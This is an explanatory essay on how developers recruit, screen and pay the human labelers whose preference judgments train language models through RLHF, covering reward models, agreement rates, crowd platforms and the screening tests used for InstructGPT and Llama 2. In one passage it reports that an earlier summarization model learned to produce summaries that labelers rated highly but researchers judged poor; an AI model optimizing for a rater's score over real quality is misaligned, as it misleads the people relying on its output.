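# Choosing the people who give human feedback to language models: education, language and demographic requirements and their trade-offs

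## What labelers do and how their judgments train a model

A large language model generates text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this in pre-training, when its developer trains it on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model is fluent but makes a poor assistant. When OpenAI researchers asked their model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it returned three more requests for stories, which was a plausible way to continue the text but didn't give them the story.

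Developers close much of this gap with human judgments. They pay people, called labelers, to write good answers and to say which of several answers is best, then adjust the model until it produces the kind of answer that labelers tend to prefer. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, so developers use the labelers' choices instead. They are therefore designing part of the model when they choose labelers by where they live, which languages they read, what they studied and whether they share the developer's idea of a good answer.

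### From written answers to a trained model

The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on the choices of contractors. The contractors watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. They were asked for comparisons because people found these easier, in some domains, than giving a clip an absolute score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to requests of almost any kind. The model from the 2022 paper, InstructGPT, is still among the best documented examples of the method.

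To train InstructGPT, about 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations, or example answers to prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these, using about 13,000 prompts in all. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler then ranked four to nine of the model's answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so it produced 6 to 36 preference comparisons, each a judgment that one answer to a prompt is better than another.

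The researchers used these pairs to fit a reward model. This is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer: a prediction of how well labelers would like that answer. In the final stage no person judged anything. The model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization shifted the model toward answers with higher scores. The quantity it maximized was, in simplified form,

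reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the probability of the answer under the model in training, and π₀ its probability under the model that had only imitated demonstrations. The second term is a penalty for drifting, and β sets its strength. As Stiennon and colleagues explain, it keeps the model from wandering into answers unlike any that the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores mean little.

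The final stage ran for 256,000 rounds, and in each one a reward model trained on the preferences of about 40 people scored the answer in place of a person. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, but they depend just as much on labelers' choices.

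Human comparisons are no longer the only training signal. When software can check answers, as in much of mathematics, developers can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one without a labeler. They also use language models to rank responses, often against written principles, which costs much less than human ranking. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the published documents of six model families and describes a growing reliance on such model-generated data. He also found that developers disclose little about how they select labelers, and that OpenAI's documents after InstructGPT contain no further details. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that much paid human work now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models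 can do.

### The formula that turns choices into scores

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of this work uses one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other, and the gap between two rewards gives the chance that a person picks one answer over the other. Training then minimizes the loss

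loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over all comparisons in the dataset.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted probability that a labeler picks A is about 69%. If the labeler picks A, the loss is −log(0.69), or about 0.37, and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeler picks B, the loss is −log(0.31), or about 1.17, and training narrows the gap, pushing a bit more than twice as strongly. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, and a single reward score means nothing on its own.

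Neither formula includes who made the judgment; the inputs are only a prompt and two answers. If 100 labelers judge the same pair and 73 choose A, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability of A is 0.73, which means a gap of about 1.0 between the scores. The gap is the same whether all 100 people slightly prefer A but sometimes choose B, or 73 firmly want A and 27 firmly want B. A developer would probably want to treat those two cases differently.

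*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out the assumption behind this, which is that every answer has one fixed utility and each labeler's departure from it is a random draw from the same distribution. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Both are reasonable ways to describe labelers' slips, but not differences in what labelers want. Collecting more pairwise comparisons does not help much either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a varied group, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. InstructGPT's labelers produced such rankings, but the loss function broke them back into pairs. To save money, most of its comparisons were also judged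 by only one labeler each, so any disagreement over them was not recorded.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the disagreement between labelers is real rather than noise, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Excluding slight preferences, the researchers found opposed choices in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then read a sample of these pairs and noted the causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. Differences in the length or detail of the answers played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, and outright errors in only 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, so these percentages are approximate, but it seems clear that most of the disagreement came from taste or vague prompts. Standard reward models predicted a clear winner on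 the contested pairs much as they did on the uncontested ones.

### What an agreement rate measures

Developers usually report disagreement as an agreement rate, the share of items on which two labelers, two researchers, or a labeler and a researcher give the same judgment. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call "quite high". In the summarization project, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

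These numbers sound better than they are. Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all two-way choices, so the informative part of the scale runs from 50% to 100%. A rate of 73% lies 23 points up a range of 50, or 46% of the way from pure chance to perfect agreement. (Statisticians call this kind of corrected figure a kappa. Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for their two datasets, though on finer scales that make the numbers hard to compare directly.)

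Very different situations can produce the same 73% agreement. In one, every pair has a better answer and each labeler, working independently, picks it 84% of the time, so about one label in six is wrong. In another, all labelers agree on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Real datasets contain some of both. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' data, one on which labelers split 11 to 11 and one on which they were unanimous.

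Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77% when they used the most common answer of three labelers instead of one labeler's answer. Agreement would not have risen if labelers were evenly split on every disputed pair, so at least some disputes had a majority side. The minority was not necessarily mistaken. Researchers who discussed comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time, perhaps because discussion exposed oversights or because somebody gave way.

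### Whose wishes the judgment should follow

A labeler who compares two answers is usually judging them on behalf of other people. For example, a landlord might ask a model for a firm letter to a tenant who is two weeks behind on the rent. The landlord wants a letter that presses the tenant to pay. The tenant will never see the conversation but benefits from a letter that states the law correctly. The developer may have told labelers to give lower ratings to letters that contain legal threats. The labeler, who may have rented all her life, has her own view too. Each of the four could prefer a different letter, but the dataset will record only one choice.

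Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned InstructGPT to their labelers' preferences and also to their own, since they wrote the labeling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers also influenced the model because they supplied most of the prompts. A customer who builds a product may want to maximize the time people spend on it, which those people may not want. People outside these groups had no direct way to influence the training. Labelers could not see the setting in which a prompt arose and had to guess what its writer meant.

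The developer's influence on labelers' judgments is easy to underrate because few outsiders read the labeling instructions. For InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A labeler comparing the same two answers under both sets of instructions would presumably have had to change her choice sometimes.

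### Three aims in choosing labelers

What a developer should look for in labelers depends on what their judgments are for. One aim is competence, which means that a labeler can tell a good answer from a bad one. This matters most when the answers are close in quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach a model format and crude refusals but little about subtle truthfulness. The second aim is conformity, which means that a labeler applies the developer's standard as the developer would. The third is representation, which means that the labelers as a group resemble the people the model serves.

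In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne makes similar distinctions, giving three possible reasons for a developer to defer to labelers. First, labelers may be extending the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for, so they should judge as the developer would. Second, they may be supplying evidence. Evidence about facts requires competent labelers, while evidence about what a community thinks requires a pool that mirrors the community. Third, labelers may have some authority to decide, as a randomly chosen jury does, in which case their claim to that authority rests entirely on representation.

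Labelers can be chosen for competence, for conformity to the developer's wishes or to represent the public, and these aims conflict. A pool that mirrors the public will contain few people who can check a proof or a drug dose. A developer who screens candidates for agreement with its own researchers, as OpenAI did in part, removes people whose dissent a representative pool would need. Coyne considers the combination of developer control and public authority "flatly inconsistent". Competence and conformity conflict whenever an expert thinks the developer's rule is wrong. Coyne allows an exception when the developer simply wants the correct answer, because conforming then means being right, and the developer should hire for knowledge. He finds competence and representation easier to reconcile in principle, since people trust juries both for who sits on them and for their chance of reaching the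 truth.

Coyne also suspects that many labelers can't tell which role they are in. InstructGPT's instructions told them to ensure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, without making clear whether company policy, community standards or their own sense of those words should settle a hard case. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the instructions also explain each word with examples. But for borderline cases, they tell labelers to ask which answer they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them. Labelers therefore decide these cases by their own preferences, although the project's researchers said they were aligning the model to the researchers' preferences.

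How to interpret an agreement rate also depends on the developer's aim. Low agreement is a warning sign when labelers are there to apply the developer's rules or to get facts right. But if they are there to represent a divided public, Coyne argues, there is no reason to expect them to agree, and a developer who drops the outliers to raise the rate is discarding views it set out to collect.

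## Where labelers are recruited: crowd platforms, freelancers and data companies

A developer can only choose among the people who apply, and who applies depends on where the developer recruits. On a crowd platform, thousands of registered workers pick up small tasks without an interview. On a freelance marketplace, a client reads profiles and hires individuals. A data company recruits the labelers itself and supplies the developer with either labelers or finished labels. Outside researchers know most about crowd platforms, because anyone with a small budget could test the workers there.

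### Mechanical Turk and its filters

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, the best-studied crowd platform, in 2005. Its customers, called requesters, posted small tasks such as transcribing a recording or filling in a survey. Workers chose which tasks to do and received the fee if the requester approved the result. Amazon said it had more than 500,000 workers, but requesters had far fewer to choose from. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 estimate of at least 100,000 registered workers, of whom about 2,000 were active at any given time. Amazon stopped accepting new customers in July 2026. A month later, it announced that the platform would close on September 30 (Mint, *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*).

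Requesters could restrict a task by workers' location, number of approved tasks and approval rate (the share of their tasks that were approved). Amazon also awarded a "Masters" badge. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, Amazon granted it using statistical models based on approval rates, time on the platform and variety of work, and workers could not apply for it. Requesters could also filter on "premium qualifications", such as income or job function, or give workers a trial task and score them on it.

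Of these filters, only the trial task measures skill at judging model answers. Approval counts and rates reflect how other requesters judged a worker's previous work. Premium qualifications are based on workers' own answers to optional profile questionnaires. Amazon reissued the questionnaires from time to time, and a worker could gain a new qualification by changing an answer.

Amazon asked Mechanical Turk workers for their country of residence and tax information and verified their identity. *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd* (2018) notes that Amazon did not disclose workers' language abilities or country of residence to researchers, who had to run their own surveys to find out. Requesters did receive each worker's ID. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, warn that a simple web search for this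 ID could turn up the worker's full name, photographs and Amazon product reviews. A requester could therefore find private details about a worker without learning whether they had a degree.

Workers' own answers about their background are not always reliable. Huang and colleagues surveyed US workers on Mechanical Turk and kept 148 responses. About 52% of respondents said that questions about age lead them to answer untruthfully, 42% said this of questions about gender, and 32% of questions about education. Some worried that their education level could count against them. Respondents named the kinds of question that lead them to lie, not how often they lie, so the 32% figure is not an estimate of how many stated degrees are false. A developer who reserves well-paid tasks for people with a certain degree or background gives workers another reason to lie.

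### How well the filters work

Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, reviewed tutorials, forums and Amazon's own blog and found that experienced requesters often advised others to set a threshold of 5,000 approved tasks or more. Workers on Reddit reported taking from a month to a year to reach 5,000, with a median of 2.25 months. The paper's abstract describes this as full-time effort, but the calculation in the body assumes 20 hours a week, which comes to almost 200 hours, or about five full-time weeks.

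The median wage on the platform was $2.54 an hour, well below the US federal minimum of $7.25. Tasks that required a record of approved work paid a median of $4.14. A developer who pays fairly but requires 5,000 approved tasks therefore hires only people who were able and willing to do a couple of hundred hours of very low-paid work first.

Kummerfeld then tested whether the long record was worth requiring. He sorted US workers into 15 groups by number of approved tasks and approval rate, and gave them two jobs with known answers. Nearly every group had 14 or 15 people for each job. One job was to mark every mention of two entities in a 244-word document, and the other was to rate the sentiment of ten short examples. Workers with approval rates below 99% did poorly on both, however many tasks they had completed, and fewer than a quarter of them reached the target score on the marking job.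 Among workers at 99% or above, those with longer records tended to do better on the marking job, but on the sentiment job those with mid-length records did worse than those with the shortest or longest.

Kummerfeld concludes that requesters could lower the threshold to 2,500 approved tasks without much loss of quality, and perhaps further for some tasks. With groups this small, one worker changes a result by about seven percentage points, so the results are weak evidence for an exact threshold. The evidence that quality drops below a 99% approval rate is stronger because the drop appeared in both jobs. Both jobs had right answers, though, and a worker's record might predict less about how well they judge matters of taste.

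The same experiment shows how much workers select themselves. In the marking job, 216 people finished the task, while 657 opened it and returned it without pay. Groups with better scores also had more people who returned it, so some of their success seems to have come from weaker candidates dropping out. Preference datasets probably go through similar sorting, with people who find it tedious to compare long answers leaving early and contributing few of the judgments.

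Requiring a high approval rate is also partly a way of requiring experience. A worker with 100 completed tasks falls below 99% at the second rejection, while a worker with 5,000 can have 50 rejections and still be at 99%. Workers complain that requesters often reject work without giving a reason. Huang and colleagues recommend a threshold of 98%, the median of what their respondents thought reasonable. They say that research supports this figure, but workers in Kummerfeld's study with approval rates of 97–98% did poorly. For their own survey, Huang and colleagues required a 97% approval rate and 100 completed tasks, and had to drop 59 of their 207 responses as spam or incomplete, which suggests that a looser filter lets in many unusable responses.

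Workers told Huang and colleagues that Amazon had not awarded the Masters badge to anyone since 2019, and 56% of respondents considered it an unreasonable filter. Amazon's help page still described automatic awards in July 2026, but help pages are often out of date. If the workers are right, any developer who asked for Masters after 2019 was recruiting from a shrinking group with no new members. Saravanos and colleagues cite an estimate that half of all workers leave within 12 to 18 months. At that rate, between an eighth and a quarter of the 2019 Masters would have remained three years later, although Masters presumably stay longer than most.

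The Masters badge did not guarantee attention either. Saravanos and colleagues gave a survey about imaginary technology products to 564 US Masters with approval rates of at least 98% and at least 1,000 approved tasks. They paid more than $22 an hour so that low pay could not explain carelessness. Of the 564, 126 people (22%) failed at least one of three attention checks. The 22% figure overstates the problem, because most of the failures came from an "honesty check" that people passed only if they strongly agreed, twice, that they had paid enough attention. At most 58 people, or about 10%, failed either of the other two checks, which looked for absurd answers, such as preferring to eat paper over fruit, and for impossibly fast completion.

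### Freelance marketplaces and research panels

Upwork is a marketplace where clients hire freelancers for a project, often by the hour. A developer can see candidates' profiles and work histories and talk to them before hiring. Even without checking references, the developer knows more about them than a Mechanical Turk requester knew about workers. With hourly pay, labelers also don't earn less when the developer asks them to work slowly.

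Prolific began as a source of participants for academic studies and now also recruits people to train AI models. Participants answer questions about themselves when they join, and researchers use those answers to decide who may take part. Researchers can easily request equal numbers of men and women, for example, but the platform's information is only as accurate as the participants' answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research* quotes a researcher who had looked for a special population on an online platform and later concluded, "Either they lied when they joined the platform, or they lied to us."

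Comparisons between platforms generally favor Prolific over unfiltered Mechanical Turk, at least for surveys. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, checked participants from five sources for attention, meaningful answers, memory of what they had just read and signs of duplicate accounts. Total spending came to $1.90 per respondent with usable answers on Prolific, $2.00 through CloudResearch, $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 through the survey company Qualtrics.

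The CloudResearch result is the most useful for a developer. CloudResearch sells filters for recruiting on Mechanical Turk, and the company has written that sampling through its service without the filters is the same as sampling from Mechanical Turk directly. If Douglas and colleagues drew on that shared population, good filtering cut the cost of a usable respondent by more than half.

The companies involved have an interest in such rankings. *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) compared several of the same sources for attention, comprehension, honesty and reliability, and three of the five researchers worked for Prolific. CloudResearch objected that a Prolific study, apparently this one, had switched off CloudResearch's quality tools, and called for its retraction. All of these studies also tested people answering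 surveys. Comparing two model answers well requires attention, but an attentive person can still judge them poorly.

### Two documented pools and their busiest labelers

Few developers have said in detail who their labelers were. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did so for an early Anthropic assistant model in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They invited US-based Mechanical Turk Masters to chat with a model and pick the better of two replies at each turn. They had also tried the general and international workforce and thought its data considerably worse, but they based this on spot checks, not a systematic study.

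About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept working with those who wrote varied and sophisticated ones, because they expected good writers to also be good judges. They did not filter workers by agreement rate. When they checked afterwards, the researchers' choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time, which they describe as poor. They had hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for light checking, though 20 people is a small group to rely on for that.

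The project settled on around 30 "select" labelers, roughly half of them Mechanical Turk Masters and half Upwork freelancers. The researchers wrote to them daily on Slack. Other Masters helped less regularly, mostly by trying to provoke harmful replies. In a typical week, the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80–85% of the select group's comparisons. Since the two halves were similar in size, the average Mechanical Turk worker produced four to six times as many comparisons as the average freelancer.

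Bai and colleagues give two reasons for this. The Mechanical Turk workers chose to take on more work, and they earned a fee per task, which rewarded quick conversations. The researchers tried to pay everyone significantly more than California's minimum wage, and they raised the fee when a slower model held people up. But under any fee per task, a labeler who spends an extra minute checking an answer earns less per hour. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and labelers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the pay. The researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on platforms such as Upwork, where they could pay by the hour.

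Pay per task cannot fully explain why a few labelers produce much of the data, because the same thing happened in OpenAI's WebGPT project, which paid everyone by the hour. For WebGPT, a model that searched the web and answered questions with references, OpenAI started with 10 contractors from Upwork, who supplied about 25% of the data, and then used the data company Surge AI to find 46 more, who supplied about 75% (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). Candidates, most of them with a degree, first did a paid trial of a few hours. The top five contractors produced about half of the data.

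The more likely reason is that people differ greatly in how much time and patience they have for this work. A comparison took about 10 minutes and a demonstration about 15, so the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons and 6,200 demonstrations took about 5,100 hours in total. If the top five worked at average speed, they spent about 500 hours each, or three months of full-time work. The vast majority of contractors surveyed by Nakano and colleagues said they enjoyed the work, but the survey went only to those who had completed at least 32 tasks, which excluded contractors who had dropped out early.

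Many people on crowd platforms treat the work as a job. In a small survey, *Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020), about 70% of the Mechanical Turk workers and half of the Prolific participants said they worked on the platform full time. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) writes that she came to rely on Mechanical Turk in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home, and that the work attracted single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities who had few other options. A project open to anyone will get most of its data from people in such positions unless it limits how much each person may do.

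A simple calculation shows how far concentration shrinks a pool. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the data that each labeler produced, then

effective number of labelers = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

The effective number of labelers is the number of equally productive labelers who would give the same chance that two randomly drawn judgments came from one person. If WebGPT's top five contractors each produced 10% of the data and the other 51 split the remaining half evenly, the squares of their shares would add up to about 0.055. The effective number is 1 divided by that sum, so the 56 contractors would count as about 18. Any unevenness within the two groups would lower the number. In Anthropic's early data, where 20 people produced 80%, the effective number cannot have been higher than about 31.

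A developer that wants labelers to apply its rules consistently may well prefer to give most of the work to five practiced people whom its researchers know by name. But if the labelers are supposed to represent the public, a few people with hundreds of hours to spare are a poor sample, and recruiting another fifty who each do a handful of tasks barely improves it. Capping the number of tasks per person would help, but the developer would have to train more people and would lose some of its best labelers.

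### Labelers who answer with AI

Crowd workers may use language models to do the tasks they are paid for. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, who estimated that 33–46% of workers used a language model to complete a summarization task on Mechanical Turk. In August 2026, press reports about the platform's closure still relied on this estimate but overstated it. Mint wrote that as many as 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models to complete tasks, and The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* put the finding under the heading "Nearly half the workers were using AI". The estimate covers only one writing task, and 46% is the top of its range.

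It also provides little evidence about preference comparisons. A chatbot can save labelers the effort of writing a summary, but choosing between two short answers takes only one click. Labelers comparing long technical answers might still be tempted to ask a chatbot which is better, and their click would leave no text to inspect. In their own survey, Huang and colleagues found spam easiest to spot in the written answers, and note that the same respondents might go unnoticed in a rating task.

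Labels copied from a chatbot defeat the purpose of hiring people. A developer who wants a model's preferences can get them directly for much less money and know that they came from a model. Copying can also make a dataset look better than it is. Suppose honest labelers agree with each other 73% of the time, and 40% of labelers copy their choices from the same chatbot, which always gives the same verdict and agrees with honest labelers 73% of the time. Both labelers are copying in 16% of pairs, and those pairs always agree. The overall agreement rate rises to 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.73, or about 77%, and a developer who checked only this number would conclude that its labelers had improved.

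Most platform defenses are aimed at cruder cheating than chatbot use. Amazon limited how many tasks a worker could do in a day, partly to stop scripts, and it checked identities. An identity check confirms that an account belongs to a real person, but that person may still paste questions into a chatbot. Minimum response times are no more effective, since 41.5% of Huang and colleagues' respondents said they use the extra minutes to work on other things. Huang and colleagues suggest software that detects AI-written text, and a paid qualifying task followed by a longer one before the main work begins. Both become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic had labelers write their own side of a conversation, which at least gave the researchers writing they could review.

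### Data companies and subcontractors

Mechanical Turk had been losing workers to newer services for years by the time Amazon announced its closure. Krista Pawloski, a data worker and organizer, told reporters that Amazon seemed to have put fewer resources into it while rival platforms grew. Mint names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies that now recruit people to train models. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that two other Amazon services in this market, SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI, also closed to new customers on July 30, 2026.

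Data companies were already supplying labelers when Mechanical Turk was still widely used. OpenAI found InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and Nakano and colleagues used Surge AI when they needed to scale up. Data companies spare a small research team the work of finding candidates, handling contracts and payment, and replacing people who leave.

How much the developer then knows about its labelers depends on how much information it asks for. Nakano and colleagues wrote the labeling instructions, checked trial work by hand and surveyed the contractors themselves, so they knew their labelers fairly well even though another company had found most of them. A developer that only orders finished comparisons may know no more than the supplier chooses to report. Its contract can specify the labelers' country or degree, but the supplier decides how to check these requirements.

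The supplier may also hire through another firm, often in a country with lower wages. The best-known examples come from content moderation. Huang and colleagues cite Facebook's arrangement with Sama, whose workers in Africa identified illegal and banned posts. Interviews with those workers, published in *TIME* in 2022, revealed severe psychological distress, which Huang and colleagues attribute to insufficient breaks and poor support. A developer that buys comparisons of model answers through intermediaries is in a similar position to Facebook, because it sets the task and the price while someone else sets the working conditions.

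The distance between labelers and researchers affects the judgments as well as the workers. In a survey by Huang and colleagues, 69% of respondents said that knowing the purpose of a confusing question would have helped. Labelers hired directly can ask the researchers, as Anthropic's did on Slack, but a subcontractor's employees have to ask a supervisor, who may not know which model the answers came from or who will use that model.

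The public loses information too. Kummerfeld, Saravanos and Huang could test Mechanical Turk's filters because anyone could become a requester, and workers discussed tasks and pay openly on Reddit and review sites. Outsiders can't hire a data company's labelers to check the company's claims about them. Some earlier crowd work was also confidential. Anthropic told Mechanical Turk workers so in its instructions for provoking harmful replies, but Bai and colleagues still published the size of their select group of workers, where they found them and how they paid them. Chalkidis's survey of more recent models found few such details. WebGPT's appendix gave the number of contractors, their sources, the basis of their pay and the share of the data from the top five contractors in two short paragraphs, so the effort of writing this down can't be what stops developers from publishing it.

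## Screening tests and agreement with the developer

A worker's record on a platform is poor evidence of how well they will compare model answers, so many developers require candidates to pass a trial task, called a screening test, before using their judgments. Because questions of taste have no answer key, researchers in the best-documented projects answered the test questions themselves and counted how often each candidate agreed with them. A high score shows that a candidate judges as the researchers do, but whether it also shows good judgment depends on the questions.

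### Training labelers to match the researchers

OpenAI's researchers began checking labelers closely after an earlier project on summaries in which, Stiennon and colleagues report, the labelers had a different idea of quality from the researchers, and the model learned to write summaries that labelers rated highly but researchers considered fairly poor. For the follow-up, the researchers wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired labelers because they had too little time to make all the comparisons themselves. Agreement with the researchers was therefore the obvious thing to measure.

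The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early labelers before writing the full instructions. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and after some of the comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who reached a minimum speed and agreement rate. During the main work, 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could see whose answers diverged and show them the disputed cases, and the researchers fired the labelers who performed worst.

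On one set of comparisons, these labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. With standard errors of 2 and 4 points, the true rates may be equal. Over the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from roughly 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A cutoff of 75% could therefore be strict or lenient, depending on which comparisons a test contains.

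For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues relied on the paid trial and on about 100 comparisons that both they and every labeler completed. The final agreement rate was 74% between researchers and labelers and 73% among labelers. They also tried to reduce disagreement by changing the task. Before giving a verdict, labelers could rate the sources behind each answer and mark which claims had support, and in a tenth of cases they had to. They judged only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backed a claim, not whether it was true, and people presumably agree more easily on that narrower question.

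The two projects' agreement rates are not quite comparable, because they treat ties differently. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs of answers. On 80 pairs, both people prefer one answer, and they agree on 64 of them. On the other 20, one person calls the answers equal and the other prefers one. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person called a tie, which would give 64 out of 80, or 80%. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie against a choice as half an agreement, which would give 74 out of 100, or 74%.

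### InstructGPT's four criteria

InstructGPT had to handle almost any request, including controversial ones, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted labelers who could recognize harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They scored candidates on four criteria.

The first screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive. The researchers marked a set of prompts and answers as sensitive if they could arouse strong negative feelings, for example by being toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political. Candidates marked the same set, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. How demanding this was depends on the mix of items. A candidate who flagged nothing would have scored 75% if a quarter of the items were sensitive, but only 50% if half were.

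The second criterion was agreement with the researchers' rankings. Candidates ranked several answers to a prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own, again with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. That is slightly higher than the agreement rate among researchers in the summarization project. This suggests that some of OpenAI's own researchers would have had trouble passing, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differed and the test may have contained easier pairs.

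For the third criterion, candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and used an average of 6 as a soft cutoff. Writing an answer is a harder test than choosing between two, where a guess is right half the time.

The fourth criterion was the candidate's answer to the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" OpenAI wanted a team that could together cover many groups, but the law did not allow it to hire by demographic group, so it relied on candidates' own answers. Candidates who wanted the job had a reason to name as many groups as possible. Since these answers had no objective score, the researchers made the final selection subjectively, using anonymized results.

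Three of the four criteria concerned sensitive text, but labelers marked only about 7% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as containing sensitive content. OpenAI was therefore selecting mainly for a small part of the work, though probably the part where bad judgment does the most damage. OpenAI also wanted people who would notice what offends groups other than the researchers' own, but under the first criterion, a candidate who recognized an insult the researchers had missed would have lost a point. The fourth criterion could make up for this only if the researchers let it outweigh a lower agreement score.

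### Llama 2's four tests

Meta's screening was longer and had higher pass marks. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, describe four tests for the labelers who wrote and compared answers for the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 model:

- A timed test of 50 minutes covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first part to continue, and an average score of 4 on the other two.
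- The second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on two written examples.
- In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers in 31 questions that members of Meta's team had already answered. They had to match the team's preferences on more than 26.
- Finally, candidates chose at least 6 of 18 prompts and wrote responses. Meta's staff judged whether these were good enough for production, and candidates needed an average above 4.

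The first test measures skill in English, and Meta's opinions about what a chatbot should say hardly affect the score. The second and third mainly measure conformity to those opinions. After Meta hired labelers, content managers continued to review their work, approving what met the guidelines, correcting small errors, and rejecting the rest with feedback.

A candidate who scores well on one developer's screening test may not do well on another's. Meta told labelers to put harmlessness above helpfulness when they wrote answers to prompts that could lead to a problematic response, while OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when it collected InstructGPT's training data. A candidate who had learned one company's rules might therefore do worse on the other's test than someone with no experience. A developer's standards can also distort its evaluations. Touvron and colleagues warn that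 the content standards in their human safety evaluation were likely to favor their own model.

### What a cutoff does to the pool

Small differences in agreement can become large differences in who gets hired. Suppose two equally large groups of candidates apply. In the long run, people in the first group agree with the researchers on 80% of comparisons and people in the second on 70%. The test has 50 items, and candidates need 38 matches to pass. If a candidate's chance of a match is the same on every item and the items are independent, then

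P(pass) = the sum, for k from 38 to 50, of C(50, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where p is the candidate's long-run agreement rate and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 50. About 81% of the first group and 22% of the second will pass. The applicants were evenly divided, but the developer ends up with nearly four people from the first group for every one from the second.

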